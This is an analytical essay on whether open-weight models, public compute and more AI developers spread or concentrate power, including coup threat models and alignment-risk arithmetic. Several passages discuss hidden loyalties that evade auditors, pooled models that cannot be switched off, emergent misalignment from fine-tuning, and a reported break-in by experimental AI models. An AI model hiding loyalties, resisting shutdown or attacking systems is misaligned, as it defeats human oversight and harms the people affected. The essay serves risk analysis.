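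Open models also tend to lag further behind on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, across 17 benchmarks in total. Developers can tune their models to do well on a public benchmark, and Epoch thinks open-weight developers may do this more aggressively. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, guessed in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was about six months behind, despite its excellent scores.

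All these comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released. Epoch can score only models with enough public results, and it warns that leading laboratories don't always release their most capable ones. Suppose a company uses a model internally for three months before selling access to it, and an equally good open model appears four months after that. Open models are then seven months behind what the company's own staff can use, and that would be the relevant gap if an executive or official planned to seize power.

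### What is a four-month lead worth?

The power an open-weight model gives those who download it depends on how fast AI is improving. If a capability doubles every *d* months and holders of open models are *L* months behind, the leader is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as they are. With a four-month lag, that is about 1.26 times if the capability doubles every twelve months and 16 times if it doubles every month.

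| Time for the capability to double | Advantage with a 4-month lag | Advantage with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times | 1.5 times |
| 5.5 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 3 months | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times |

The 5.5-month row uses Mozilla's doubling time for the length of tasks that closed models can handle. At that speed, a four-month lead is useful but probably not decisive. A ministry whose AI can handle fourteen-hour tasks would not obviously overpower opponents whose AI can handle eight-hour ones. If task length doubled every month, open models would have to stay within ten days of closed models to limit the closed models' advantage to a factor of 1.26.

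These ratios aren't ratios of power, since being able to do tasks 16 times as long doesn't make a group 16 times as likely to carry out a coup. The extra capability may make no difference until the leader can do something defenders can't detect or resist, such as hiding a model's loyalty from the defenders' best auditing tools. But a lead of several doublings makes the leader more likely to reach that point before anyone else does.

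Such rapid progress would most likely come from AI that does AI research, which might also lengthen the lag. Open-weight developers currently stay close partly by distilling the closed models that companies sell to the public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July 2026 company statement that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. A company that kept its best models for internal research would give these developers nothing new to distil, while its own AI researchers would have the newest models and the most computing power. People who download open-weight models would be further behind, and each month behind would count for more, just when the company might be most tempted to use its lead.

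Followers may speed up too, since they can also use AI for research. The lag might then shrink as fast as the doubling time, which would leave the leader's advantage unchanged. A little evidence supports this. Mowshowitz notes that the AI Security Institute's estimate of the cyber lag fell from six to ten months in 2025 to four to seven in 2026, and thinks the two lags represent roughly the same amount of progress, because "the months are denser now". However, both estimates come from a time when followers could still learn from the leaders' public models, before the kind of runaway internal progress that Forethought worries about.

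### Equal weights, unequal workforces

Someone who downloads exactly the same model the leader has may still be much weaker, because running AI costs money. Kimi K3's weights are made up of 2.8 trillion numbers, called parameters. Just loading them would take 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each. Smaller models are easier to run but less capable. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best one that fits on a single graphics chip scores twenty-three points below.

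Moonshot itself didn't have enough computing capacity to meet demand for K3, so it stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

Suppose an AI worker writes a million tokens (words or parts of words) a day. At K3's listed price of $15 per million output tokens, it costs $15 a day, ignoring the cost of what it reads. A security ministry spending $1 million a day could run about 67,000 of these workers, while a newspaper spending $1,000 a day could run about 67. Both have the same weights, but the ministry can read a thousand times as many private messages or search a thousand times as much software for flaws. The newspaper may not need to match this, since one good investigation can expose a plot. It would be at a much greater disadvantage if it had to defend all its systems against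 the ministry's workers.

A holder without enough hardware to run the model can rent some, or pay a hosting company to run it. Seven providers were already offering K3 through the service OpenRouter when Willison wrote about it on the day of its planned release. A customer rejected by one provider could try the other six, which is much better than depending on a single developer. But the customer still needs somebody with a data centre, and a government might be able to pressure all the providers within its borders.

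### Less concentration, or concentration somewhere else?

The market for closed models is highly concentrated. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated that three providers account for roughly 88 per cent of US enterprises' use of language models through programming interfaces, counting only models in live use. The figure appears in the World Economic Forum article, whose author, Hrant Kostanyan, works for Reflection, a developer of open-weight models. The estimate presumably leaves out companies that run downloaded models on their own machines, since they don't need to buy access.

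Open models do much better on OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many models. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens there in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of the eight, according to Mozilla, which supports open-source AI. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they may be unusually willing to try cheap ones. Neither figure describes the whole market.

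Open models can limit a monopoly even if their market share is small, because customers can threaten to switch to them. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson argues that without open models, a handful of companies could charge far more and keep much of the value that users now enjoy. A customer facing high prices needs only a model that is good enough for the job, and last year's model may do. People resisting a coup may need AI nearly as good as the plotters', so an open-weight model that strongly limits a monopolist could still be a weak defense against a coup.

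In an August 2026 post on X, Amodei wrote that AI tends to concentrate power because of its scaling laws, the regular way models improve as developers put more resources into them. He said open weights help somewhat but are nowhere near sufficient, because they "simply shift the concentration somewhat" to whoever has the most computing power, which he took to be roughly the frontier laboratories again and perhaps hardware makers.

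Amodei has an interest in the answer because he runs one of those laboratories, and his opponents have interests too. Nvidia signed Microsoft's July industry letter in favour of open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi observes that Nvidia would benefit if many organisations ran AI models and none was strong enough to design its own chips. This fits Amodei's claim that hardware companies might gain power from open weights.

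The investor Gavin Baker, whose exchange with Amodei led to the post, had argued that there are only two ways to deal with a dangerous technology like AI: let a few companies and politicians control it, or spread it as widely as possible. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that society needs a variety of AI systems for the same reason it needs a variety of media. In TechFeed's summary of the debate, neither of them answers the point about chips. LeCun doesn't really need to, because a small newspaper can add to the variety of opinion without having as many AI workers as the government.

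I think the calculation above supports Amodei on the number of AI workers, but "shift" understates what changes. With a closed model, nobody can use frontier AI against the developer's wishes, however many chips they own. With an open model, any cloud company, bank or government with a large data centre can run it at scale without the developer's permission. Few organisations have such data centres, but they outnumber the frontier laboratories. They also have different interests, which makes them closer to what helped defeat coups in De Bruin's research than millions of people with one graphics chip each. However, any flaw or secret loyalty in the model would be present in every copy they downloaded.

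Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in a post on 17 July 2026 (reproduced in full in onusoz, 2026) that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in AI. If a free competitor soon matches every expensive model, companies have less reason to pay for the next one. Ball thought that a world dominated by open models could end with the state providing AI as a public good, which he called "full AI communism". He recalled many people lobbying him, when he worked in government, for a federally funded data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models and give them away.

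If Ball is right, open weights could eventually lead to a single government paying for all frontier training in place of several rival companies. The public would still get each model, but officials might get it first and could decide whether to publish the next one. Anyone who worries about a head of state with an obedient AI workforce would see this as a serious concentration of power. Nvidia and other companies that profit when people use AI could also pay for open models, so this outcome isn't inevitable.

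Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained open models, agreed with half of this in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. He expects cheap open models to reduce the leading laboratories' profits and make it harder for them to raise money, which would slow development of the most advanced AI. But he considers this good for society because it leaves more time to solve hard problems and gives any one company less control. Onusoz rejected the first half too, replying that nothing speeds up progress as much as sharing knowledge openly.

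A slowdown would also make the lag matter less. If investment fell enough for a capability to double every six months instead of every three, a developer with a four-month lead would have 1.6 times the capability of those behind it, instead of 2.5 times. Open weights would then protect people partly by slowing the leaders, as well as by giving everyone else a copy.

There was little sign of such a slowdown in the summer of 2026. Stratechery argued that the alarm over Kimi K3 was exaggerated, because the leading laboratories didn't have enough chips to meet demand for frontier AI. It also expected those laboratories to have the lowest costs for a given quality of work, since K3 reportedly needs many more tokens than its closed rivals for the same work. A month after K3 appeared, Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue.

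## Can public compute and more developers do better?

People who download a model depend on others to train the next one. Public compute and new developers could end that dependence, but both are expensive because a frontier developer needs enormous numbers of chips. Research ideas spread through papers and staff who change jobs, and anyone can copy a model once its weights are public, but nobody can copy a data centre. The computing power used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010, according to figures cited in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). A developer also needs chips to test ideas before a big run and to run the model afterwards.

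### Public programmes in late 2026

The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF). It began as a pilot in January 2024 and has supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. In 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to turn the pilot into a lasting service (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). That money pays for coordination, a web portal and user support, while federal laboratories, universities and companies own the computers. NSF has also announced $100 million for state and regional computing hubs.

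Applicants to the pilot had to work at a US institution, such as a university, a non-profit, a public agency or a small company with a federal grant. Accepted projects lasted twelve months, according to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a page from a government supercomputing centre. Guidance from the NAIRR Pilot (2025) required every project to have an AI component.

CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* estimated in 2024 that the pilot's machines together equalled about 5,000 H100s, then Nvidia's standard chip for training AI. Meta alone planned to own 350,000 by the end of that year. One ageing supercomputer, due to close that October, provided 87.5 per cent of the pilot's capacity. The computing time set aside for AI projects allowed about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a little over half of what Epoch AI estimates Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, and a twentieth of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5. If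 100 projects had shared the time equally, each would have had one two-thousandth of the GPT-5 figure. The pilot has added machines since then.

California's planned public computing cluster, CalCompute, has no machines yet. The state's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, calls for a report setting out a plan for the cluster, due by 1 January 2027 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*). But the section on CalCompute takes effect only if the legislature funds it, according to the text at CounselStack, a legal database. The state left CalCompute out of its budget in May 2026. An independent group then assembled the planning consortium itself, with the approval of the responsible state agency (StateScoop, *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace*, 2026). Some Californian colleges are building their own data centres and designing alternatives to ChatGPT, though they still work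 with commercial providers (Echelman, *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers*, 2026).

The European Union has larger plans. Its supercomputing body, EuroHPC, has a budget of €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. According to California Compute, a group that campaigns for CalCompute, this money helps fund a network of "AI factories", public computing centres that researchers can use for free, with fifteen planned by 2026. One EuroHPC machine, JUPITER, is among the world's ten most powerful, and another of its class should arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

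In July 2026 the EU also invited bids for seven much larger "gigafactories", which Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) describes as sites for training new AI. The EU hopes for more than €10 billion of public money, including money from member states, and another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reported that only about €1 billion had been committed. An official notice for a November event, EuroHPC JU's *User Forum Webinar* (2026), still called the gigafactories "future".

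According to California Compute, Britain's AI Research Resource has £300 million for researchers based in the UK. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, had about 5,400 Nvidia chips when it opened in 2025.

Switzerland has used public compute to train a language model, Apertus. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025 with its training data and code as well as its weights, so an auditor looking for a secret loyalty would have much more to examine than with most open-weight releases. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is slightly more than the estimate for Kimi K2.5, yet Apertus was well behind the frontier when it was released. Large training runs need talented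 researchers as well as chips, as Pilz and colleagues point out.

| Programme | Budget | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR operations centre, US | $35 million over five years | Moving from pilot to permanent service |
| NSF regional hubs, US | $100 million | Announced |
| CalCompute, California | None | Consortium writing a report |
| Empire AI, New York | $400 million | University consortium |
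| EuroHPC, including AI factories | €7 billion, 2021–2027 | Running |
| EU gigafactories | €30 billion hoped for, a third of it public | Open for bids in July |
| AI Research Resource, UK | £300 million | Running |

These budgets are much smaller than what the largest companies spend. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of up to $740 billion. At that rate, Amazon spends the operations centre's whole five-year award in about an hour and a half. At $1.20 to the euro and $1.35 to the pound, everything in the table adds up to about $45 billion, or 6 per cent of the companies' total. That percentage overstates the public share, because it compares budgets lasting several years, and private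 money that may never arrive, with one year of company spending.

The companies spend some of their money on things other than AI computers, and they use many of their chips to run models for customers. Still, a public programme with less than a tenth as much money cannot make hundreds of research groups into frontier developers. It could perhaps support one if it turned most of the others away, but these programmes mostly exist to give many people access.

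### What happens without any policy

Training gets cheaper even if governments do nothing, because chips do more calculations per dollar each year and better algorithms need fewer of them. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues.

Pilz and colleagues, adapting earlier work by Tucker and colleagues on data, describe this with two functions. An investment *i* buys *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, which produce a model with performance *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance, so the leaders improve as well (the performance effect).

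Imagine a large company, a medium-sized one and a university group, none of which can yet train a model that finds serious software flaws. As training becomes more efficient, the large company gets there first, then the medium-sized company, and eventually the university group. By then the large company has a better model, so the university group is still behind even though the capability has spread.

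The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of the delay. Chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and image-recognition algorithms needed half as many operations every nine months. If both trends hold, the cost of a given result halves about every six and a half months. A developer with 1/*R* of the leader's budget then takes about 6.5 × log₂*R* months to reach the leader's present level. A developer with a hundredth of the budget would take about three and a half years. Each time the leader doubles its budget and the follower doesn't, the delay grows by about six and a half months.

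Results from 2025 and 2026 support the prediction that leaders stay ahead, but followers have caught up much faster than this calculation suggests. Training Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of the operations that Epoch estimates for GPT-5. If better algorithms halved the computation required every nine months, a developer with an eleventh of the leader's computing power should be about 31 months behind, but the best open-weight models were only about four months behind on average.

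Part of the difference may come from a poor estimate for GPT-5, or from language-model algorithms improving faster than image-recognition ones. But the basic model also assumes each developer has only what it trains itself. In practice, followers distil the leaders' models and copy methods the leaders have shown to work.

Leaders can widen the gap by spending more. The basic model assumes constant budgets, but Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the largest investors had been doubling their spending on training every two years. Capital spending is a different measure, but the same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and their plans for 2026 imply a doubling time of about fourteen months. Leaders also keep their algorithms more secret than they used to. OpenAI published details of how it built GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4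 in 2023.

The leaders' advantage shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Once a model reads handwritten digits almost perfectly, a better one is of little use, and everyone else can catch up as training gets cheaper. Some work that protects against a coup, such as searching government contracts for suspicious payments, may have a similar ceiling. Hacking probably doesn't, because attackers and defenders compete directly and a small advantage may decide who wins.

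This natural diffusion weakens the case for subsidies a little, since some of what they would achieve will happen anyway. It also means a government cannot keep a dangerous capability in a few hands forever by declining to spread it. Pilz and colleagues suggest preparing defences before such a capability spreads, and regulating the largest developers because they are likely to encounter new dangers first. This approach works less well where attack is much easier than defence, as it may be in biology.

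### Pooling computers

A group that can't afford a data centre could pool its machines with others' to train one model. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposes doing this on a very large scale. Long works for Pluralis Research, which develops the approach.

Volunteers are unlikely to provide enough machines. The largest volunteer network, Folding@home, peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS (1.2 billion billion calculations a second) in March 2020, when two million devices joined to study the coronavirus. Meta's planned 350,000 H100s could do roughly 300 times as much. Bitcoin pays people to contribute, and in 2022 its machines used about 17 gigawatts of electricity, around seventy times what Meta's chips would draw at full power. Bitcoin's machines can't train AI, so the comparison shows only that payment can attract hardware on that scale.

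Slow internet connections are another obstacle. During training, chips must constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, and connections inside a data centre are about 2,000 times faster than the ordinary internet connections Long considers. Newer methods exchange less data, and some can cope when machines drop out or send false results. As of late 2024, no system could do all three at once with a frontier-size model.

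Early pooled models were very small. In one project, volunteers used home computers to train a language model with 72.5 million parameters in 22 days, which would have taken a standard eight-chip server more than three months. Another group trained a billion-parameter model over fast connections and lost only about 20 per cent of the speed of a data centre. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1, a ten-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens using machines spread over three continents. By the same rule of thumb as for Apertus, the training took about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly a thousandth of the estimate for GPT-5. Nous Research began training a 40-billion-parameter model over the internet in 2025.

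Under Long's proposal, unlike with open weights, nobody could download the finished model. Each participant would store a piece of it and own a share in proportion to the computing power they contributed. They could use the model or sell access, but only through the network. Otherwise, someone could copy the model, run it more cheaply in a data centre and leave the contributors with nothing.

The network would have many owners, but companies with large data centres could join, and whoever contributed the most would have the most influence. Long accepts this but thinks smaller participants would still have more say than they do now. His stronger argument is about secret loyalties. The training data, the algorithms and every change to them would be public, which is close to the access Forethought wants auditors to have. He goes too far in saying this would eliminate the risk of hidden dangerous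 behaviour, because developers who know exactly what went into a model can still be surprised by what it does.

Long thinks the greatest danger is that nobody could switch the model off. A company can cut the power to its own data centre, but a pooled model would keep running as long as enough participants stayed online. If the model were profitable, participants would have a reason to stay and newcomers would have a reason to join. Even if most people wanted to stop it, a minority with enough machines could keep it running. Nobody can recall published weights either, but the owner of each copy can at least turn that copy off.

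Long suggests that in an emergency, outsiders could join the network during training and deliberately send bad corrections until the run fails. But any network that pays contributors needs to detect bad work, and the better it gets at this, the less likely the emergency measure is to work. The last resort might be to disrupt communications physically. Long still thinks that openness and shared control would make pooled training safer overall than today's arrangements. That judgement depends on participants noticing a problem and agreeing to act, even though some of them would lose money if they did.

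### When are developers independent?

The number of independent developers depends on whose power they are supposed to check. Suppose five companies train frontier models. All five are based in the United States and buy Nvidia chips, and three rent space from the same cloud company. Four of them could resist an executive at the fifth, but a president could send all five the same order.

Some suppliers can also cut off a developer faster than others. A cloud company can do it within minutes. A chip supplier can refuse the next order, but the developer's existing chips keep working and become outdated over several years. A government can force either company to stop supplying the developer, or restrict the developer directly, as the US Commerce Department did with its export restrictions on two Anthropic models.

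Cloud and chip suppliers are both highly concentrated. California Compute says Amazon, Google and Microsoft control two-thirds of the global cloud market. Europe's gigafactories would own their data centres, but Stan points out that the chips would still be American. A European developer using a gigafactory could keep working if an American cloud company cut it off, but would struggle if the US government blocked chip exports for years.

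Public programmes also rely on the companies whose power they might be expected to balance. Nvidia pledged $30 million in support to the NAIRR pilot and Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits, according to NSF. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in model access for research on safety and social effects, and Anthropic gave access to ten researchers working on climate change. These gifts are useful, but a company can decline to renew them, and researchers who depend on them may hesitate to annoy the donor.

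A government that pays for computers gains influence over who can use them. According to Bruch, NAIRR's new operations centre is aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up science with AI. The link is innocuous, but officials who allocate computing power could favour their allies, and in an emergency a president might take over a federal data centre. Public compute could then add to the AI workforce of a leader it was meant to restrain.

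The CalCompute statute contains a small version of this problem. It specifies fourteen members for the planning consortium. The secretary of a state agency appoints eight, and legislative leaders appoint six. The consortium dissolves after its report, so these appointments need not determine who would run the cluster, but a permanent board with the same balance would give the governor's administration a majority.

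Public compute does more to divide power if several governments own it, or if legislatures and universities control some of it. Washington wouldn't control a California-owned cluster in normal times, and one leader would find it harder to control seven European sites under different national governments than a single federal centre. Dividing control this way is closer to the separate chains of command in De Bruin's research on coups. Even so, armies would need a way to turn computing power into resistance.

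### Computing power for checking other people's models

Inspecting a frontier model costs much less than training one. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR used about $400,000 of AI access to investigate after OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face. The $35 million for NAIRR's operations centre would pay for that much AI access in about 87 investigations.

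But OpenAI provided the access for free and could refuse next time. METR also used a model from the same family as the ones that took part in the attack, so it might share whatever flaw or hidden loyalty the investigators were looking for. An investigator with public money could choose a model from another developer.

California may move in this direction. In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency recommended using CalCompute to let independent researchers test advanced AI, StateScoop reports. The agency proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organisations. Daniel Romo, the consortium's director, supports this but sees testing as only part of the purpose. He also wants communities to have some control over a technology that makes many people feel helpless.

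Investigators can run open-weight models on public machines, but to examine a closed one they need the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it, however much computing power they have. A legal right of access to closed models might therefore do more for oversight than thousands of extra chips.

Public compute can also help people use models they already have. NAIRR's operations centre costs an average of $7 million a year. At Kimi K3's listed price, the same amount would pay for about 1,300 of the AI workers described earlier. Opposition parties, courts and newspapers could do a lot with that many, though a ministry spending $1 million a day would have about fifty times as many.

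A new developer emerges only when someone trains a new frontier model, not when they use or inspect an existing one. Among the programmes above, only the gigafactories seem large enough for that. Each would have a little over €4 billion if all the hoped-for money arrived. A site shared among hundreds of users would mainly create more holders and better auditors. One that devoted most of its chips to a single project might produce a new frontier developer, which would then have to make its own system safe.

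## Why does each added developer become a danger if alignment is hard?

The argument that extra developers add danger when alignment is hard has four premises:

1. Any attempt to train a frontier system may produce a misaligned one, and the developer may deploy it without noticing.
2. Each developer decides for itself what to train and deploy, and nobody can stop all of them.
3. A single misaligned system can cause a catastrophe once someone deploys it, even if other developers' systems are aligned.
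4. Developers' failures are at least partly independent, so one can fail where the others have succeeded.

If all four are true, more developers mean more risk, even if none of them is malicious or careless. Competition might add to that risk by making developers less careful.

### Drawing from the urn

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered whether the United States should merge its leading efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They thought a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they were very unsure.

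On the forum LessWrong, Aaron Scher commented that they had left out an important argument. He compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned systems. Better alignment research raises the share of aligned systems in the urn, but every project that builds an AGI draws another ball. The urn comes from Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", in which the balls are new technologies and one of them might destroy civilisation.

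Scher would like people to draw as rarely as possible and inspect each ball carefully. They would use any aligned system they found to improve alignment research, and draw again only when they were confident of the result. He argued that when there are many projects, they have no common process for deciding to stop.

Suppose each of *n* developers has a probability *p* of deploying a misaligned system that causes a catastrophe. If their failures are independent, the chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

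| Risk per developer | 1 developer | 5 developers | 50 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 22.6% | 92.3% |

When the total risk is small, it is roughly *n* times *p*. Fifty developers with a risk of 0.1 per cent each are about as dangerous as five with a risk of 1 per cent each. A policy that multiplies the number of developers by ten would have to make each one ten times safer to keep the total risk the same.

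A modest estimate of today's risk is less reassuring if the number of developers grows. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10 per cent. If the risk were 10 per cent with five independent developers, each would have a risk of about 2 per cent, and fifty such developers would bring the total to 65 per cent.

The value of *p* depends on testing as well as training. Suppose one training effort in five produces a misaligned system, and developers catch three-quarters of these before deployment. If every misaligned system they deploy causes a catastrophe, *p* is 5 per cent.

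Developers also differ in how much risk they pose. Four developers with a risk of 0.5 per cent each have a total risk of 2 per cent, and adding a fifth with a risk of 20 per cent raises the total to 21.6 per cent. When risks vary this much, who joins matters much more than how many join, so subsidising a cautious university consortium carries a different risk from subsidising whoever applies first.

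A developer also takes the risk again each time it trains a new frontier system. Five developers that each train two systems a year will make fifty attempts in five years. If each attempt carries a 1 per cent risk, the total risk is 39.5 per cent, even if no new developers join. Limiting the number of developers is therefore not enough if those that remain keep training new systems. Scher argues for fewer projects partly because a single project could decide to stop.

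Each extra developer adds less risk than the one before. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a sixth developer adds 3.9 percentage points to the total risk, while a fifty-first adds only 0.4, because a catastrophe is already very likely with fifty. Someone who is sure that dozens of risky developers will exist anyway therefore has little reason to object to one more. The argument against adding developers is strongest while the field is small, as it is at the frontier today.

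The number of developers may not stay small. In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Bergal (2020) imagined a very large number of people becoming able to build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. She thought this could happen suddenly if individuals got much more computing power and unsafe AGI was much easier to build than safe AGI. Large organisations might not be able to keep their software secret from people determined to get it. Falling training costs could also increase the number of developers, whatever governments do.

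Scher applied the same arithmetic to theft, with invented numbers. In the example, hackers have a 50 per cent chance of stealing a model from a single project. With three separately defended projects, the hackers may have to divide their efforts, so their chance at each falls to 33 per cent, but they still have a 70 per cent chance of stealing at least one model. They could then run it without its developer's safeguards. Hadshar and Davidson think the US government could probably protect several projects well enough, though they say they are not security experts.

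### What if all the developers make the same mistake?

Bostrom's worry about correlated failure applies to alignment methods too. Developers learn from one another, and if they all rely on the same method, they may succeed or fail together. With perfect correlation, the risk stays at *p* however many developers there are.

Developers' risks are probably somewhere between fully independent and perfectly correlated. Let *s* be the chance that the common method has a fatal flaw, and *r* the chance that a developer makes a fatal mistake of its own. The total risk for *n* developers is then 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)ⁿ. If *s* is 4 per cent and *r* is just over 1 per cent, a lone developer has a risk of 5 per cent, as in the bottom row of the table. Five developers have a total risk of 8.9 per cent, compared with 22.6 if their risks were fully independent. With fifty developers, the small independent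 risks add up to bring the total to 43 per cent, compared with 92.3 under full independence.

Not knowing how hard alignment is has a similar effect. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is easy, with a risk of 0.1 per cent per developer, or hard, with a risk of 9.9 per cent. With fifty developers, the total risk would be 4.9 per cent if alignment is easy and 99.5 per cent if it is hard, an average of 52 per cent. Putting the average risk per developer, 5 per cent, into the formula would wrongly give 92.3 per cent. Anyone with only a rough guess at *p* should therefore work out the total for each plausible value before averaging.

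A second developer is useful against secret loyalties because it is independent of the first. But independence also makes alignment risks add up faster, so they add up fastest among the developers that do most to check one another's power.

### When does a copy count as a new draw?

Copies of a model that are run unchanged are as aligned or misaligned as the original, so a million downloads do not add a million separate chances of misalignment. But if the original is misaligned, publishing it spreads that one failure to many places.

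Running more copies of a model can still reveal a rare flaw sooner. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every ten million tasks. A company that runs a million tasks a day will see this about every ten days, while users who together run a hundred million a day will see it about ten times a day. But all these incidents come from one training effort, so fixing that model's training would prevent them.

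Retraining, by contrast, can change what a model tries to do. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models also behaved badly on requests that had nothing to do with programming, though the training examples contained no such behavior. So someone who downloads an aligned model and fine-tunes it for a narrow purpose could accidentally make it misaligned.

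New tools and goals can also change the risk a model poses, even if its weights stay the same. A model that is harmless when it answers questions may cause harm when someone gives it a bank account, the ability to run programs and an instruction to make as much money as possible. Its developer may never have tested it in a similar situation.

An open-weight release therefore leads to more than one draw, but far fewer draws than downloads. Most people who download a model change it little, and most retrained versions probably remain similar to the original. They are also less capable than the best closed models, at least at first, which lowers the chance that a failure would be catastrophic. By contrast, anyone who trains a new frontier system, whether in a private laboratory or on public computers, adds a full draw.

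### When the most optimistic developer decides

Adding developers can increase the danger even if all their systems have the same flaw, because more people can decide to deploy one. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines situations in which any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. The members all want what is best for everyone but disagree about whether the action would achieve it. If each follows their own judgment, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a landowner, thought a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

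In the paper's model, the action has a true value, and each person's estimate of it includes a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so the action is harmful, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the action is worthwhile. With four people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50 per cent. As the group grows, the highest estimate tends to get further above the true value, even though the average estimate gets closer to it.

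Suppose five companies have used the same method to train very similar AI systems. Deploying such a system carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and each company would accept up to 5 per cent in return for the benefits it expects. They estimate the risk at 14, 12, 10, 8 and 4 per cent. The average estimate, 9.6 per cent, is close to the true risk, and four of the five companies would vote against deployment. But each company decides for itself, so the one that estimated 4 per cent goes ahead.

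Now suppose that each company has a 15 per cent chance of estimating the risk at below 5 per cent and therefore deploying. The chance that at least one deploys is 15 per cent with one company, 56 per cent with five and 96 per cent with twenty, so the risk of catastrophe rises from 1.5 to 5.6 to 9.6 per cent. The risk can't exceed 10 per cent however many companies join, because either all their systems have the same flaw or none do.

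The unilateralist's curse and the urn argument both use the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, but *p* means something different in each. It is the chance that someone misjudges the action in the curse, and the chance that a system turns out badly in the urn argument. Scher wrote that if every draw had the same outcome, his argument would look a lot like the curse.

Better information would help in only one of these cases. If the five companies pooled their evidence and agreed on a risk of 10 per cent, none of them would deploy. But fifty developers could each know that their separate system carries a risk of exactly 1 per cent and reasonably consider that acceptable, yet their combined risk would still be 39.5 per cent. Preventing this requires a limit on how many systems the group deploys, because nobody has made a mistake that better information could correct.

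People can also allow for the curse without talking to one another. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares it to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much, so sensible bidders bid a little less than they think the item is worth. In one version of the model by Bostrom and colleagues, when two people are able to act, each should do so only if they estimate the value of acting at more than 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

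*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, develops this idea with the example of scientists who must each decide whether to publish a risky paper. A scientist's choice matters only if nobody else publishes. In that case, the others presumably think publishing is a bad idea, which is a reason to doubt her own judgment. But they may be holding back because they reasoned the same way, so their silence is weaker evidence than it seems. In the post's solution, scientists who favour publication publish only some of the time. With fifteen scientists whose impressions are right 75 per cent of the time, each one who favours publication should publish with a probability of about 15 per cent. By the post's formulas, the chance that someone publishes a harmful paper is then about 43 per cent, compared with 99 per cent if everyone follows their first impression. A majority vote would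 reduce it to about 2 per cent.

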